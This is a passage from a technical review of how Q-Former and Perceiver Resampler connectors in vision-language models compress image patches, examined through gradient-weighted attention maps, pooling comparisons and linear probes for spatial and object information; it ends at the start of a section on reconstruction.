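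The method first runs the model on an image, a request for a description and the correct caption from the dataset, and stores every attention matrix $A$. It then takes one word of the caption and computes the gradient $\nabla A$, which measures how much the model's score for that word would change if each attention weight changed slightly. The relevance matrix of a single layer is

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big].$$

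Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and the mean is over the attention heads. An attention weight contributes much only if it is fairly large and increasing it would raise the chosen word's score.

The next step combines the layers. A running matrix $R$ starts as the identity matrix, so each vector is relevant only to itself, and every self-attention layer updates it:

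$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

The added term passes relevance through intermediate vectors. If one vector drew on a second, which had drawn on a third in an earlier layer, the first also receives some relevance from the third. A similar rule handles cross-attention.

Running this through the language model gives a text-to-query map, with one score for each query output. Running it through the Q-Former gives a query-to-patch map, with one row per query. Their matrix product is the text-to-patch map:

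$$R_{\text{text→patch}} = R_{\text{text→query}} \times R_{\text{query→patch}}.$$

Suppose a word has relevance 0.8 for the first of two queries and 0.2 for the second. The first query's scores for three patches are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The word's relevance for the patches is then 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18. The method then averages the maps over all the words in the caption. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) had already multiplied two gradient-weighted maps of this kind in BLIP-2 to decide where to crop an image.

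Because the gradients come from the caption, a query's relevance map can change with the caption even when its attention weights stay the same. R-GAE estimates which patches would support the words in a given caption, whether or not the model would have written it.

Yao and colleagues compared R-GAE with raw attention on one example. The raw text-to-patch map highlighted an irrelevant piece of sky, an error they traced to the language model's last layer, where each position already mixes content from many others. The query-to-patch maps were similar under both methods, so the gradients added little information about what individual queries attend to. This is probably because their Q-Former has only one cross-attention layer.

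### Zebras, remote controls and "double abstraction"

Yao and colleagues trained a two-layer Q-Former, initialized from BLIP-2's weights, inside a copy of LLaVA-1.5 in place of the usual connector. The Q-Former compresses 576 patch features to 64 query outputs. Their figures arrange the 64 queries in an 8 × 8 grid, but only for display, since a query has no position in the image.

In a photograph of zebras, different queries had high relevance for whole animals, parts of their bodies, their striped coats, the grass and the distant background. Yao and colleagues conclude that the queries extract concepts such as objects and attributes. They also found many near-duplicates among the queries. For example, in a photograph of several remote controls, two queries had almost identical maps, both centered on the bottom-right panel of the same remote.

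That photograph is also their main example of lost detail. Its caption mentions a remote with purple and red buttons. With a connector that keeps all 576 vectors, the model's text-to-patch map highlighted the correct remote. With the Q-Former, the query maps missed the buttons, and the text-to-patch map highlighted the wrong area. The Q-Former version also missed a boy's red and white tennis shoes in another picture, but it found an orange Nissan pickup truck in traffic.

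The paper doesn't mention that the query in the first row and third column of the grid is both among the most relevant for the remote control and the one that highlights the truck. If this query has a fixed role, that role is broader than either object. It might highlight whatever the caption is mainly about, or the language model might give more weight to that position in its input, but two images are not enough to tell.

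Yao and colleagues attribute their findings to "double abstraction". The Q-Former first reduces the patches to a limited set of concepts, and the language model then abstracts again from those concepts, guided by the text. On this account, the language model cannot recover details that the Q-Former discards, and the Q-Former needs extra training to learn a task that the language model could do by itself.

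However, the maps do not show that the color of the buttons was missing from the query outputs. Relevance would also be low if the outputs contained the color but the language model could not read it or did not use it, or if the color reached the queries through other patches. Averaging relevance over the caption makes the maps even harder to interpret, because "purple" counts no more than any other word.

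*Slot-VLM* and *DeCo* both report that queries overlap, but they disagree about whether a single query has a recognizable subject. Xu and colleagues found that individual queries mixed several concepts, while Yao and colleagues found queries that focused on subjects such as zebras and grass. The two papers examined different models and used different kinds of maps. *Slot-VLM* shows every attention head separately, while the R-GAE maps in *DeCo* merge the heads and keep only the attention that supports the caption, which could make a query look more coherent than it is. Xu and colleagues want the connector to form cleaner concepts, whereas Yao and colleagues want it to stop forming concepts at all. Both groups chose their examples while arguing for a replacement for the Q-Former, and neither reports how often the patterns occur across a dataset.

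### Average pooling as a test of the claim

If double abstraction is the problem, a connector that only shortens the list of patches should do better. Yao and colleagues tried the simplest such connector, average pooling. It divides the image into a grid and averages the patch features in each cell, and a two-layer network then resizes the averages for the language model. They trained several connectors with the same encoder, language model and data. Training used about 558,000 image-text pairs, followed by 665,000 instructions. Each compressing connector produced 144 vectors.

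The paper reports gains of 0.9% on general benchmarks, 7.1% on locating objects and 2.9% on open-ended questions. These figures closely match the average relative gains over C-Abstractor, a connector that combines convolutional layers with pooling. The differences from the Q-Former in the table are mostly much larger. The table's first column of scores is the average of three tests that involve drawing a box around a described object. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present, VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in images, and VizWiz has blind people's questions about pictures they took.

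| Connector | Vectors | Locating objects | POPE | VQAv2 | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 144 | 12.4 | 79.0 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 37.8 | 84.5 | 70.9 | 55.9 | 47.8 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 40.4 | 85.9 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| No compression | 576 | 44.9 | 86.8 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 50.2 |

With this amount of training, pooling clearly beats the Q-Former on everything in the table except VizWiz, and the gap is by far the widest in locating objects. That fits the claim that the Q-Former loses spatial detail. It is weaker evidence for double abstraction, because C-Abstractor also applies several learned layers before the language model and still scores close to pooling. On a separate set of six spatial tasks, C-Abstractor averaged 54.4, pooling 56.0 and the Q-Former 40.9. C-Abstractor and pooling both keep the vectors in a spatial grid, so the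 Q-Former's loss of that grid explains these results at least as well as abstracting twice does.

Training may also explain part of the gap. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has its advantage when training data and computing power are limited. In *Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization*, Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) report 74.67% on VQAv2 for a Q-Former with only 32 outputs, compared with the 65.6% that Yao and colleagues obtained with 144. Balaji and colleagues used a newer vision encoder, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, but it does show that a Q-Former can score higher than 65.6%. Without compression, their model scored 81.4%.

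The benchmarks also used 144 vectors, while the maps came from a Q-Former with 64. Each pooled vector averages a 2 × 2 block of patches at 144 vectors and a 3 × 3 block at 64. Yao and colleagues warn that pooling can erase fine detail at high compression, possibly more severely than connectors that compress by meaning. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both kinds of connector at 64 vectors, also in LLaVA-1.5, and pooling has no general advantage there. The resampler led on VQAv2, 74.1 to 72.6, and on two broad benchmarks, while pooling led on POPE, 85.4 to 83.4, and on GQA, 58.8 to 57.7.

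### Measuring diversity, importance and order

A few studies use measurements instead of visual inspection. In *X-Former*, Swetha, Yang and colleagues added a second vision encoder, trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, to a BLIP-2-style model and tested whether the queries became more varied. For each image and caption in a COCO test set, they computed a 32 × 32 table of similarities between the image's query outputs and vectors from the text. They combined each row into one score per query, then averaged over queries and images. By this measure, their queries were 7% more diverse than BLIP-2's.

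The measure is indirect because it compares queries with text, not with one another. Two outputs could be equally similar to a caption while containing different details, such as a dog in one and a beach in the other. The 7% is also relative to BLIP-2, so it doesn't show how much BLIP-2's own queries overlap.

Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CATP*, tested whether attention identifies the queries that matter. For each image patch, they ranked BLIP-2's queries by their attention to it, then summed the ranking scores over all patches, heads and layers to measure each query's importance. They removed the lowest-scoring queries before passing the rest to the language model, and measured accuracy on a tenth of a visual question answering dataset.

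The full model answered 52.1% of questions correctly. With 16 of its 32 queries it answered 41.1%, and with four, 23.3%. Rankings from the first cross-attention layer alone did better, at 44.2% and 30.2%. Keeping the four outputs with the largest magnitude gave 8.9%. Attention thus contains some information about importance, though it is hard to say how much without a random selection for comparison. The middle layers gave much poorer rankings than the first and last, so a published map may depend heavily on the choice of layer. Deleting half the queries lowered accuracy by at least 7.9 points, which suggests that the outputs are not simply copies of one another. However, the language model had never received fewer than 32 vectors in training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. Patching experiments can test redundancy more directly.

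Another way to look for stable roles is to average each query's maps over many images. *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) did this over the whole CIFAR-10 validation set for a Perceiver that classifies small images. Its 64 queries had become aligned with positions in the image, so the network behaved much like an ordinary vision transformer. These roles depended on the training scheme. When some of the queries were withheld during training, the first query instead attended to a large part of the image, with slightly more weight in the middle. Averaged maps can show which positions a query favors, but they would miss a query that attends to dogs wherever they appear, because its attention would be spread across the averaged map.

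The order of the queries is arbitrary in an ordinary resampler, but training can make it meaningful. Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, drew a new number $m$ at each training step and used only the first $m$ of 256 queries. The first two queries take part in every step, and the last two only when $m$ is 256. After training, a user can keep as many queries as the task needs, starting from the first.

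The average score over 11 benchmarks was 59.4 with all 256 queries, 58.3 with 64 and 49.0 with only two. A version trained without the ordering scored 58.8 with 256. Going from 256 queries to two lowered the score by 15.8 points on VQAv2 but only 2.6 on ScienceQA, where Hu and colleagues suspect that performance depends mostly on the language model. The early queries evidently carry broadly useful information, but this is a result of the training method and provides little evidence about BLIP-2 or Flamingo.

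Hu and colleagues also mapped one randomly chosen query at each of four settings, from 8 queries to 256. They conclude that the model focuses on overall concepts when it has few queries and on local details when it has many. One random query per setting is weak evidence for this. Their resampler has a single cross-attention layer, and unless the queries also attend to one another in that layer, a given query takes the same average over the patches regardless of how many other queries there are. The differences between the maps could then come from the choice of query or from the language model's gradients.

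### What attention leaves out

A raw attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the values $v_j$ that they multiply. A patch with weight 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09. A patch with weight 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, yet the map shows it as nine times fainter. R-GAE partly corrects for this, because the gradient with respect to $a_{ij}$ depends on $v_j$:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j ,$$

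where $s$ is the score of the chosen word and $o_i$ is the query's weighted average of the values. The correction keeps only the part of $v_j$ that affects that word. A query could carry the exact shape of a button and still get no credit for it if the caption mentions only color.

Near-identical maps are good evidence that two queries are redundant, provided the maps match head by head. All queries share the same value vectors, so two queries with the same weights in a given head receive exactly the same average from it. But if one query attends to a wheel in the first head and a license plate in the second, and another query does the reverse, their head-averaged maps are identical even though they extract different information. The duplicates in *DeCo* come from maps that combine the heads, so they may not meet this condition.

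Queries with different maps can still encode the same content, because the vision encoder has already mixed information across the image. The feature at a patch of sky can contain information about the bus below it. Lee and colleagues measured the similarity between patch features of the same image, averaged over 500 images, and found that it rises steeply in the encoder's last layers, which they attribute to the repeated mixing of global context. R-GAE traces relevance back only as far as the encoder's outputs, so its maps assign relevance to patch features, and the information in those features may come from pixels elsewhere in the image.

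Self-attention in the Q-Former also mixes content among the queries, so information that query 7 gathers in an early layer may end up in the output of query 20. Xu and colleagues' maps show one cross-attention step, so they cannot capture this mixing. R-GAE captures it approximately by multiplying relevance matrices.

The other half of the text-to-patch map, the language model's attention to the query outputs, can also be misleading because some image vectors are "sinks" that attract a great deal of attention while contributing little. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that removing these vectors from the input did not measurably reduce performance, and that the attention moved to sinks in the text prompt.

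In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of what attention reveals about detail. They used 4,370 TextVQA questions for which they knew the box containing the answer. Like Yao and colleagues, they multiplied a text-to-query map by a query-to-patch map, but they used raw attention. They then divided the result by the map for a generic request to describe the image, which removes places that attract attention whatever the question. To score each map, they divided the attention inside the answer's box by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. A ratio above 1 means that the answer's box receives more attention than the average box elsewhere.

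The ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5. BLIP-2's queries never receive the question, so their maps are the same for every question about an image. If all 32 maps were also identical to one another, the product would have the same shape for any question, dividing it by the generic map would leave a constant, and the ratio would be exactly 1. The queries must therefore attend to at least somewhat different places, although the paper does not draw this conclusion, and the language model tends to favor the positions of queries that attend near the answer.

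The ratio was about as high when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, so they could attend to the right region and still give a wrong answer. Text size strongly affected accuracy. BLIP-2 answered 36.3% of questions correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image, but only 12.1% when it filled less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the right region raised accuracy on the smallest text to 55.8%.

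These failures do not establish that the queries are where detail is lost. LLaVA-1.5, which has no learned queries, also did worse on the smallest text, falling from 50.7% to 39.4%, so some of the lettering may already be unreadable in the patch features. The cropping experiment cannot separate the encoder's effect from the connector's, because an enlarged crop gives the encoder more pixels per letter and also gives the connector a simpler picture to compress.

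## Probing query outputs for spatial information

An attention map shows which patches a query drew on but not what its output vector contains, which researchers test with probes. They run a trained model on many labeled images, save some of its internal vectors, and train a small classifier or regressor, the probe, to predict a property such as an object's position from those vectors. If the probe succeeds on new images, the vectors contain information about that property in a form the probe can use.

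The simplest probe for a resampler joins the query outputs end to end and applies one linear layer. For a yes-or-no question about a Q-Former's 32 outputs, it computes

$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [z_1; \dots; z_{32}] + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $b$ and the 32 × 768 = 24,576 entries of $w$. Because each query has its own weights, the probe can make use of which query carries what. If query 7 always covered the top left corner, for example, an object's location would lie partly in which output represented it. A probe that first averaged the outputs would lose that clue.

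### Three tests of location

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) applied this probe to the Q-Former from BLIP-2's first training stage, which had not yet been connected to a language model, and to the Q-Former from InstructBLIP, which had been trained to provide input to the language model Vicuna-7B. In every test, the Q-Former received an image and a piece of text, and the probe received only the query outputs.

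The first test uses RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. The probe must predict the four coordinates of a box around the object. By the usual convention, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

In the second, Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), the task is to judge whether a caption about the relative position of two objects, such as "the cat is under the table", is true of the image.

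Pantazopoulos and colleagues designed the third task, Region Cell Matching (RCM), to be easier. They divided each image into a 3 × 3 grid and assigned the described object to the cell nearest the center of its box. Each caption combines the object's RefCOCOg phrase with the name of a cell, such as "top left". Half of the captions name the wrong cell, drawn evenly from the other eight, and the probe classifies each caption as true or false. The dataset has about 46,000 training and 5,500 test examples.

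Each test has a frozen version, which trains only the probe, and a joint version, which also trains the Q-Former. The paper treats the joint scores as an upper bound for the frozen scores. The table gives test accuracy in percent. ViLT is a transformer of similar size that processes image patches and words together without compressing the patches into queries.

| Model | RefCOCOg | VSR | RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
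| Chance | Not reported | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, frozen | 30.26 | 64.97 | 69.49 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, joint | 71.72 | 80.50 | 81.35 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, frozen | 19.92 | 55.72 | 63.08 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, joint | 69.34 | 76.99 | 80.86 |
| ViLT | 68.93 | 71.53 | 83.25 |
| Humans | Not reported | 95.40 | 92.29 |

Joint training brings both Q-Formers close to ViLT on RCM and above it on the other two tests. Models built to locate described objects still do better on RefCOCOg, at 83% to 85%. The human score on RCM comes from five people who judged 100 examples each. It excludes examples they assigned to several cells or considered factually wrong, so it reflects the clearer cases.

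The frozen RCM scores are above chance, but reaching them requires very little knowledge of location. A reader who knew only whether the object was in the left third of the image, and accepted every caption consistent with that, would score 75%, compared with 69.49% for BLIP-2's frozen probe. The reader would accept all the true captions. They would reject captions naming six of the eight false cells when the object is in the left third, and three of the eight otherwise, which averages to half of the false captions over the whole grid.

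### Where the frozen probes fail

The VSR scores vary widely with the type of relation. The table leaves out a small group of unclassified relations.

| Relation | Examples | BLIP-2 frozen | BLIP-2 joint | InstructBLIP frozen | InstructBLIP joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | inside, touching | 74.56 | 83.94 | 66.14 | 83.15 |
| Projective | left of, behind | 62.87 | 78.29 | 54.21 | 74.61 |
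| Adjacency | alongside | 61.94 | 68.86 | 57.44 | 62.98 |
| Proximity | near, far from | 60.15 | 81.95 | 40.60 | 78.95 |
| Orientation | facing, parallel to | 56.93 | 67.15 | 58.39 | 67.88 |
| Directional | toward, away from | 42.05 | 75.00 | 38.64 | 68.18 |

Adjacency and orientation remain difficult even after joint training. The directional scores are below chance, but the group probably contains only 88 captions, since all four scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 88. With so few captions, 37 correct answers are compatible with guessing. The high topological scores may partly reflect common sense, since a reader who never saw the picture could guess that a cup is more likely to be on a table than inside it.

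To see which kinds of objects lowered accuracy, Pantazopoulos and colleagues grouped the RefCOCOg results into broad categories, such as animals and furniture, and computed rank correlations, which range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With BLIP-2's frozen Q-Former, accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the size of the objects' boxes and at −0.51 with their distance from the center of the image. The values for InstructBLIP were 0.66 and −0.63. The researchers conclude that the Q-Former summarizes the most central things in an image and ignores outliers.

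A probe with almost no information about location could produce the same pattern by always predicting one large box in the middle, which would be correct mostly for large, central objects. The paper gives no score for such a fixed prediction, so it is unclear how much of the 30.26% reflects information in the queries. After joint training, the correlations weakened to 0.45 for size and −0.42 for distance in both models. With only 12 categories, a correlation of 0.42 is too weak to rule out chance.

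The layer-by-layer results don't support the idea that location was readable in the Q-Former's earlier layers and then disappeared. BLIP-2's scores on VSR and RefCOCOg rose toward the later layers, while InstructBLIP's fluctuated within a narrow range. But a Q-Former's early layers are not closer to the image, as a vision encoder's are, because the queries attend to the patch features repeatedly. The rising scores are therefore consistent with the queries gathering information gradually, but they don't show how much of the information in the patches never reached the queries.

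The last variation replaced the linear layer with deeper, nonlinear probes. With four layers instead of one, BLIP-2's accuracy rose from 69.49% to 70.71% on RCM and stayed at about 65% on VSR. InstructBLIP gained more, from 63.08% to 69.29% on RCM and from 55.72% to 59.09% on VSR. On RefCOCOg, BLIP-2 scored 30.26%, 32.08% and 34.49% with one, two and four layers, and InstructBLIP scored 19.92%, 25.01% and 34.49%.

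The repeated 34.49 may be a misprint, because the two models differ on every other entry in that comparison. If the InstructBLIP figure is wrong, that model's largest gain from a deeper probe is uncertain, but the six-point gain on RCM would remain.

### What frozen failure and joint success imply

Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that spatial information is "largely absent" from the frozen outputs, that the compression could in principle preserve it, and that object-aware training objectives are needed for the outputs to contain it.

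The scores with frozen resamplers support a weaker version of the first conclusion, that linear probes trained on this much data could extract little usable information about location. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's gains with deeper probes to spatial understanding built up inside the probe. The gains do show that the information is hard to read, but the information itself must have been in the query outputs if the probe correctly predicts object locations in new images beyond what the text gives away. The same reasoning applies to reconstruction experiments, which train larger networks to recover the patch features.

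The amount of training data also affects the probe's accuracy. A linear classifier with 24,577 parameters can fit almost any random yes-or-no labeling of 46,000 points, provided the points have no special alignment. A probe this large can easily learn accidents of its training set and do poorly on new images, even if better weights exist. Pantazopoulos and colleagues tuned the learning rate and training length, which helps, but they do not show how accuracy changes with the number of examples. If accuracy were still rising at 46,000 examples, the frozen scores would understate what a linear probe could achieve with more data.

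A linear probe and a language model can get different results from the same kind of vectors. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues prompted the whole InstructBLIP model and compared its scores for a positive and a negative answer, it was right on 61% of VSR and 51% of RCM. The linear probe scored 55.72% on VSR and 63.08% on RCM. The language model may have done better on VSR because it extracted relations that the probe missed, or because it relied on what is plausible. On RCM, the query outputs contained some information about location that the probe could read but the model failed to turn into correct answers, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, its instruction training had included no similar task.

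Joint training teaches the Q-Former the task, so the outputs being tested are no longer those of the original model. Instead, the trainable Q-Former and linear layer together form a powerful probe of the patch features. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) uses a small module of this type for that purpose, with four learned queries that extract evidence of camera movement from a frozen vision encoder. The joint scores show that the patch features contain a good deal of information about location and that learned queries can extract it, so a general failure of the vision encoder cannot explain the low frozen scores.

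The joint-training results are weaker evidence about how much the compression can hold. In joint training, the Q-Former receives the phrase and needs to locate only the object it describes. The answer is four numbers for RefCOCOg and one yes or no for VSR and RCM, so it is unsurprising that 32 output vectors, with 24,576 numbers in total, have room for it. An image-only resampler has a harder task because its outputs would have to contain the locations of all the objects that a later question might mention. Joint training shows that the architecture can carry the answer to one spatial question at a time, but it doesn't test whether 32 vectors can hold the layout of a whole scene.

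The conclusion about objectives is plausible, because training on location labels clearly improved the results. But no experiment in the paper changes the original pretraining objective while keeping the data and architecture fixed. The improvement also doesn't show that a Q-Former would learn a general representation of layout that transfers to other kinds of questions. Testing the jointly trained module on relations or objects left out of its training would help show whether it does.

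### Queries that have already read the text

*Lost in Space* probes query outputs computed with the phrase or caption as input, whereas the general-purpose BLIP-2 gives its language model outputs computed from the image alone. Those outputs also come from different weights, because the second training stage changes the Q-Former further. For InstructBLIP, the probed outputs are closer to what the language model receives, because the queries also receive text in normal use.

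This could bias the results for BLIP-2 in either direction. With a phrase as input, the Q-Former can use all its outputs to represent one object, which should make that object easier to locate. But image-text matching, the only first-stage loss that let the queries attend to text, trained them to indicate whether a caption fits the image, not to encode coordinates.

The matching loss may also explain why BLIP-2's frozen Q-Former did better than InstructBLIP's. VSR and RCM test whether a caption fits an image, much like the matching task, and the linear classifier used for matching is a special case of the linear probe in which every query has the same weights. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest instead that InstructBLIP's Q-Former may have lost fine detail during instruction training because a capable language model kept the error low without it. Probing image-only outputs could help distinguish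 the two explanations, since the matching task would give BLIP-2 less of an advantage there.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues excluded Flamingo's resampler because it has no text input, so their study provides no direct evidence about Perceiver Resamplers. A probe that reads only the resampler's outputs can't identify which object a phrase refers to. If the probe also received the phrase, it would have to combine text and image itself, which they thought would make comparisons uninterpretable. They considered taking vectors from inside the language model of IDEFICS, an open model in the Flamingo family, but decided that the extra layers would make the comparison with a Q-Former unfair.

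A probe with its own text input could still be informative if it were applied separately to the patch features and the query outputs, since it would have to combine text and image in both cases. *COMiT* (2026), a study of compact image representations, describes a suitable design. A frozen text encoder turns the subject, relation and object into vectors, and a shallow transformer takes these together with the image vectors and predicts whether the relation holds in the image. Other tests could avoid text, for example by having the probe output the grid cell of the largest object.

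### Which controls would settle the matter

A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the vectors make easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in language models. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

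A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have done almost as well on the real task by memorizing words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4).

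The control works because the random tags stay the same between training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorizing them. Shuffling labels separately for every image is a much weaker check, because the shuffled labels don't carry over to new images, and even a probe that memorizes its entire training set will score at chance. For RCM, a closer counterpart to the ELMo control would assign a random answer to each combination of object category and grid cell, and keep it across images. The probe could learn those answers from the text input alone. If it did about as well on them as on the real task, a large part of its real-task score could come from memorized captions.

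*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity on the grounds that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the control may look nothing like the task it is supposed to check. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that obtains the answers by prompting a language model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Scores on random controls also vary from draw to draw, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measures its results against the spread of the controls as well as their average.

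For the frozen Q-Former, the main concern is a low score, which memorization controls can't explain. The missing comparison is the same kind of probe trained on the patch features. If that probe also scored about 69% on RCM, the Q-Former would have made location no harder to read than it was in the patch features. If it scored 85%, the Q-Former would have made location harder to read or removed it. A plain linear layer on ViT-g/14's larger array of patch features would have nearly 15 times as many weights and a greater risk of overfitting, so both probes should first reduce their input to the same size.

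Other controls would isolate the contribution of the text. Replacing the image with a blank one would show how well the probe can do from the caption alone. This matters because some RefCOCOg phrases may mention where the object is. Another control keeps the image and swaps the text. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) does this by recomputing the outputs of an instruction-dependent resampler, which has 48 queries per camera view, with an instruction taken from elsewhere in the dataset. A Q-Former with random weights would provide a floor for the frozen scores. Training the same random Q-Former jointly with the probe would show how much the joint scores depend on BLIP-2's pretraining.

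### Counting, object identity and color

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran matching probes before and after the Q-Former, training a linear classifier on the average of the vectors at each point. They compared the probes with the model's written answers. The counting and spatial images come from PaintSkills, a set of rendered scenes, with one to four objects to count and four possible spatial relations. The dog and bird tests each have 15 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

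| Task | BLIP-2 encoder | BLIP-2 queries | BLIP-2 answers | InstructBLIP encoder | InstructBLIP queries | InstructBLIP answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 96.6 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 |
| Dog breeds | 93.6 | 92.0 | 23.5 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 12.0 |
| Bird species | 92.0 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 13.0 |
| Spatial relations | 50.4 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 26.8 |

The Q-Former reduced accuracy very little on the first three tasks. Although averaging can erase counts, the average of BLIP-2's 32 outputs was enough to distinguish one object from four. The written answers were far worse. BLIP-2 was at chance on counting, even though the number could be read from its query outputs. Part of that failure may be because BLIP-2 was not trained to follow instructions. The images were also easy, with at most four objects in front of one of 13 backgrounds.

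The dataset's design could explain why the spatial probes reached only about 50% even before the connector, a result that Chandhok and colleagues attribute to the vision encoder. *DALL-Eval* (2022), which introduced PaintSkills, explains that each scene comes from a text such as "a car is right to a dog", and that objects and relations are evenly distributed. The same picture also fits "a dog is left to a car". A probe without the text could decode the layout perfectly and still have to guess between left and right, which would limit its accuracy to about 50%. InstructBLIP's 57.0% is above that limit, as one would expect if its queries had received a question naming the objects in order. If this explanation is right, the scores don't show how well either the encoder or the Q-Former encodes spatial relations.

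Chandhok and colleagues ran a control with shuffled labels, and the probes performed at around chance. They report this control only for LLaVA-NeXT, which has no Q-Former. The control is also weak because shuffled labels don't carry over to new images, so even a probe that memorized them in training would score around chance there. The study's comparison between encoder and queries is more useful.

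Other evidence also supports the view that information about object categories survives compression. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear classifier on the last layer of BLIP-2's language model. It reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, against 86.5% for a linear classifier on the vision encoder. The details needed for those classifications must have passed through the 32 query outputs.

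A resampler can even make object identity easier to read. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) probed mPLUG-Owl, whose connector closely resembles a Q-Former, using grayscale images of 708 kinds of object. A linear probe recognized objects much more accurately from the connector's outputs than from the patch features of the model's own encoder, and accuracy changed only slightly after the language model's first layer. The connector must have put information already in the patch features into a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

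The same study also uses probes to predict an object's typical color, such as yellow for a banana, from a picture without color. Probes on mPLUG-Owl's language model reached 40.6% accuracy, compared with about 14% for always choosing the most common color. Chen and colleagues did not run the color probe on the connector's outputs, and the test removes visible color, so it does not show whether a detail such as the purple buttons on a remote control survives in the queries. None of these studies probes a resampler's outputs for lettering either.

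*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer with a test that requires counting objects of each color. It examines Qwen3.5-27B, whose connector reduces 676 vectors per view to 169 by merging neighboring patches instead of using learned queries. The probe predicts 12 counts, and an example is scored as correct only if all 12 are right. With the same design and training procedure at both points, the probe succeeded on 61.7% of examples before the connector and 65.0% after it. Earlier probes in the paper averaged the vectors and trained on only about 80 objects at a time, while the later ones read individual vectors and had more training data. A probe that fails may therefore need more examples or a better way of combining vectors. Repeating this before-and-after comparison on Flamingo's resampler or BLIP-2's Q-Former would supply much of what *Lost in Space* lacks.

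### Probing one query at a time

All of these probes combine or average the query outputs, so they can't show whether an individual query, such as query 7, has a distinct role. No published study appears to have trained a separate probe on each query output of a Perceiver Resampler or Q-Former and compared the results.

*Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) trains a separate probe for each vector position at each layer of the vision-language model Molmo, resizing the images so that they all produce the same number of vectors. Each probe has two hidden layers and predicts a property such as the largest or most common object in the image. Accuracy that varies widely between positions would mean that some vectors specialize, while similar accuracy everywhere could mean that each vector carries a summary of the whole image. In a resampler, the positions would be query numbers, so the results would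 apply only to the trained model being probed.

The scores for individual queries would need to be compared with the score of a probe on all the outputs together. If each query alone gave 65% and all 32 together gave 66%, the queries would be largely redundant for that property. If each gave 51% and all of them together gave 80%, the property would be spread across queries, and no single one could be said to encode it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found a pattern like the second in the vision encoders of several models. Probes for counting did better on the average of all the vectors than on the last one alone, probably because the objects are spread over the image. Probing the outputs with one query left out at a time would show whether any query holds information that the others lack.

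Image and video tokenizers, which compress pictures so that a decoder can rebuild them, suggest what such tests might find. *MoETok* (2026) zeroes the output of each of 256 queries in turn and measures which pixels change. For one group of queries, the changed region closely matches the region they attend to. Queries in another group attend to different places in different images, and removing any one of them barely changes the pixels. *TrackTok* (2026) zeroes individual outputs in a video tokenizer. Single outputs cover whole objects when the tokenizer has an added component that encourages clustering, but only a fixed patch of the frame when it doesn't.

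These experiments remove outputs instead of probing them. The tokenizers are also trained to reconstruct images, which pushes them to cover every part of the picture. BLIP-2's training on captions puts much less pressure on its queries to divide up the image this way.

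## Reconstructing patch features from query outputs

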